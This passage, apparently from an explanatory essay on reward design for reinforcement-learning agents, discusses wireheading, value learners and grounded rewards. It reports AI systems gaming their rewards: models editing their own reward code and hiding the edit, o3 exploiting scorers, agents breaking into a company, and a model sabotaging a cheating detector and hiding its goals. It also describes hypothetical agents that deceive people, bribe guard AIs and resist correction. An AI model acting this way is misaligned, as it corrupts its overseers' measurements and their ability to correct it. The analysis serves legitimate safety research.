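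| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model | Chess, or perhaps some special kind of training |
| Testing the two models is cheap | An agent with very few possible actions |
| An agent with enough options could secure its reward | Physical limits that nobody has identified |
| A far more capable agent would beat people who tried to stop it | An agent only slightly more capable than people |

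One remedy would be to cover the camera during training and press a button to signal that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model that also fits the data, in which the reward is the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. Enough training of this kind might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider plausible, and Cohen would like researchers to test this.

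He is more pessimistic about using other AI systems as guards. If the guards also learned from reward, a very capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them permanently, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Turner made a different prediction in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. As in shard theory, reward strengthens whatever led to it, and he points out that this need not include any thought about reward. In the interview, one of the hosts compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where the dogs don't have to know they are being selected.

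Cohen gives the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games. To learn what counts as success in each one, the agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

This reply is strong for agents that keep learning their goals while in use, but weaker for agents that stop receiving rewards after training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They had learned to pursue something other than the reward or the coin, like the robot that values cushions. Cohen regards such mistakes as a failure to keep an open mind, and expects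 them to limit what an agent can do.

The order in which an agent learns things may also matter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, cites a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats persistently pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. They learned to seek the stimulation only after they had felt it. However, someone who has never taken heroin can know that it would produce intense reward and avoid it for that reason. On Turner's view, an artificial agent that already valued the man's comfort might likewise leave the wristband alone, because it could foresee that tampering would change what it cared about.

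### An agent that is unsure what to value

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey's *value learner* has no fixed reward to maximise. It starts with a set of possible *utility functions*, each of which scores complete histories of observations and actions, and it updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. It scores an action by

Σₕ P(h | action) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

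where h is a possible history and u is a possible utility function. In words, the agent considers every future that the action might lead to, scores each future by all the utility functions, and weights each score by how probable that utility function would be in that future.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone should go to the customer's office if the customer is there and to their home otherwise, so it learns which utility function is correct by learning where the customer is.

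Such an agent could treat the number from the camera as evidence about what is good. It would then gain nothing by putting a sheet of paper in front of the lens, because that would make the evidence worthless. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx makes a similar proposal about reward in general, which closely resembles Wentworth and Lorell's account of human values. De Font Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause.

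A value learner can pursue the state of the box only if that state has effects the learner can detect. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* assigns rewards to states defined by their observable consequences, because an agent could never learn about a state that no experiment could reveal. The state of the box meets this condition because the agent can remove the sheet of paper and look.

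Dewey's proposal leaves the hardest part to the designer, who must supply the rule P(u | h) that connects evidence to values, because a primitive signal can provide evidence but not the rule for interpreting it. If a high camera reading counts as proof under this rule that all is well, regardless of what produced it, the agent has the same reason as before to hold up a sheet of paper.

Another defect of the formula is that it can score deception above honesty, because it evaluates each future by the utility function that would be probable in that future. Suppose a delivery to the office is worth 6, a delivery to the customer's home is worth 10, and the customer is equally likely to be in either place. If the drone finds out where the customer is and goes there, its expected score is 8. If it first sends a false message that brings the customer home, its expected score is 10.

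Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents have an incentive to steer their own learning in this way, and described an "indifferent" agent that has none because compensation cancels any gain from steering. If the message changes the correct destination from the office to the home, the drone loses the 4 points it would have gained, so its expected score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, the same as for honest delivery. This removes the drone's reason to lie, but doesn't give it a reason to stop someone else from misleading it.

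Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function, as an electrode does, from tampering with its inputs, as the sheet of paper does. To address the first, they propose an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function. That function would give a low score to a future in which the agent had replaced it and stopped doing its job. To address the second, they suggest computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that had covered the camera would still believe that the box displayed 0.6. This solution requires a reward function that can identify the right belief inside a learned model, which is Byrnes's symbol grounding problem again.

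### The case for grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are much more optimistic about simple signals. They predict that the next generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces this view to Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", which argued that the largest advances come from machines that learn with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge.

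Silver and Sutton object to rewards that come from a person judging an agent's answer before seeing its effects. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them will mark down an excellent recipe that no expert would have thought of, whereas someone who eats the cake can report that it was delicious. They call a reward *grounded* if, like the eater's report, it depends on what an action did in the world. Their other examples include heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and how much a headache hurts.

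No single measurement would suit every task, so Silver and Sutton suggest that users could state a goal in words. If a user asks for help with getting fit, a neural network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction would then guide adjustments to the network, much as ground-truth signals correct Byrnes's thought assessors. Silver and Sutton expect that people could correct a badly chosen reward as they noticed its effects. For example, if an agent were told to make paperclips, people could change its reward well before it used up the Earth's resources.

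In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make such agents care about people. A capable fitness assistant could raise its reward by falsifying the step count or by bullying the user into walking. Adjusting the reward according to the user's satisfaction would make satisfaction the new target, which the agent could reach through flattery or threats. The agent would also have a reason to resist changes to its reward, because they would lead it to abandon its present goal.

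Silver and Sutton's defence works best while agents are weak enough for people to notice and reverse the agents' mistakes. Byrnes's objection is about agents that can anticipate being corrected. Both sides could be right about the systems they have in mind. The remaining question would then be whether an agent that people corrected many times while it was weak would still welcome correction later, and neither essay can settle that by argument.

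In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes two ways training can fail. The first is *specification gaming*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, for example by replacing a program's tests with code that always reports success. The second is *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent's learned value function diverges from the true reward. An agent that plans ahead uses this function to judge plans before carrying them out. Training makes the function resemble the true reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ when the agent thinks of something new, and the reward can correct the agent only after it has carried out the plan.

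Cohen's agent with the sheet of paper exploits a flaw in its reward, while Langosco's agents learned values that didn't follow the reward. Making the learned values follow the reward more closely would reduce the second risk, but would make the agent better at exploiting any flaw in the reward.

In another essay from 2025, Byrnes argues that rewards based only on outward behaviour will tend to produce deceptive agents. If a designer punishes an agent each time she catches it lying, "don't lie" and "don't get caught" fit the punishments equally well. He thinks human social instincts partly avoid this problem because they respond, through thought assessors, to what a person is thinking, so even a secret lie can feel bad. He has not worked out how to write a reward function that does the same for a machine.

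### Several modest goals instead of one

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues argue that designers should also copy the way animals are harmed by too much of a good thing. They propose giving an agent several *homeostatic* objectives, each with a target that it can overshoot or fall short of, instead of one reward that can grow forever. The drive formula has this property. If the penalty for each goal is the squared distance from its target, the penalty is 16 for missing one goal by 4 units, but only 4 for missing four goals by 1 unit each. The agent therefore has a reason to attend to whichever goal it has neglected most and to stop accumulating something once it has enough.

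This addresses the paperclip problem more directly than it addresses tampering. The magic box never shows more than 1, so Cohen's agent already has a bounded reward at each step. It would build a fortress to make a good reading more certain. Cohen imagines an agent that can cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. If it hopes to collect a reward of 1 each year for a million years, and would lose all of them in a failure, the improvement is worth 0.0000009 × 1,000,000 = 0.9, or a little less than one year's reward. An agent with a separate goal of saving energy would not build the fortress if it valued the energy required more than this gain, whereas an agent without that goal would build it for any gain at all.

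Cohen says it is unclear how to build a dislike of spending energy into an agent. Yoshida and colleagues did it for their four-legged creature by subtracting a penalty for effort from its reward, but their simulation could compute effort exactly and the creature had no way to alter the result. A robot would need a meter to measure its effort, and it might be able to tamper with the meter, as it could with a camera.

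*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models respect this kind of limit. The models repeatedly chose how much to consume while trying to keep one or more quantities near a target, or to harvest a resource without exhausting it. They often did well at first, but in longer runs they sometimes switched to consuming as much as possible, or pursued one goal and ignored the others. They seldom recovered afterward.

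These were small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they received their goals in a prompt. The results suggest that an agent can understand a target and still drift away from it, but they don't show what an agent would learn if its training reward had been homeostatic from the start. Yoshida's creatures, which learned to balance two needs, are better evidence on that point.

### What trained models pursue

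Until recently, most of this debate relied on thought experiments and small games. Researchers can now use reinforcement learning to train large language models on a reward that only imperfectly matches what the researchers want, then observe how the models behave in other situations.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then tested whether it would edit a mock-up of the code that computed its own reward, a form of cheating it had not been trained on. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

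METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found much more frequent cheating in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, it searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

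An agent that exploits a scorer might want a high score for its own sake, or it might simply have learned that this is how to finish a task. The most informative experiment on this question is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. It had three stages:

1. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. One was to end the program early with a code that signals success.
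2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked, and it learned to use them.
3. They tested it in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests.

The model's behaviour got worse in many ways around the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide those goals.

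The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same in both versions, but the model learned different things from it depending on whether cheating counted as a betrayal or as part of the exercise.

None of the three robots described at the beginning fits this result well. A model that valued only high scores would have no reason to sabotage a detector unless it expected the detector to lower its score, and it would gain nothing from the change of prompt. Turner's picture fits better, because the reward seems to have strengthened a whole way of behaving that the model associated with cheating. But the model didn't have to discover the tricks itself, and the experiments don't show what an agent would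 do if it could secure its reward permanently, the case that worries Cohen.

### Starting with the concepts in place

The model in that experiment had already learned the concepts of cheating and betrayal from human text. A robot built on such a model would also have a concept of pain before it received any reward. The wristband would only have to pick out a concept the robot already had, much as the earlier device learned from a single shove which gesture meant no. In this respect, pretraining makes it far easier to establish a reward concept from a primitive signal than it is for a newborn animal or a genome.

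Byrnes has sketched a way to use this, in which people watch videos and mark the moments that show human flourishing. The marks would train a thought assessor, which would probably become linked to the model's existing concept of flourishing. The designers would then reward the agent according to how strongly its thoughts activated the assessor. Byrnes calls this a lousy plan with a better than zero chance of working. A reader objected that no one could tell whether the assessor had generalised wrongly, and Byrnes agreed that current methods for inspecting a model's thoughts would probably not be good enough.

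Pretraining also supplies the wrong concepts. An agent that has read about pain has also read about wristbands, sensors and falsified readings, so it can represent the proximal model as easily as the distal one. Having the right concept also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. For example, when METR asked o3 ten times whether its exploits matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

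A language model could also serve as the judge. Its designers could tell it in plain words to reward the robot for easing the man's pain and to penalise it for touching the wristband. Byrnes predicts in *Foom & Doom 2* that this advantage won't last, because he expects a later kind of AI to learn from reward functions written in code. However, designers might continue to use judges that understand language. But the judge needs evidence of what happened to the man. If it relies on the wristband, a camera and the robot's own report, the robot could deceive it by altering all three.

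The engineer's best opportunity is probably to create cases during training where the signal doesn't match the man's pain, while the robot is still too weak to do harm. For example, the wristband could slip off now and then, and the man could say that he was still in pain. A robot with no concept of pain might need thousands of such cases to learn the pattern, while one that began as a language model might need only a few. Each correction would still reach the robot through another signal, the man's voice, and a robot that learned to value his reports of comfort could have a reason to frighten him into giving them.
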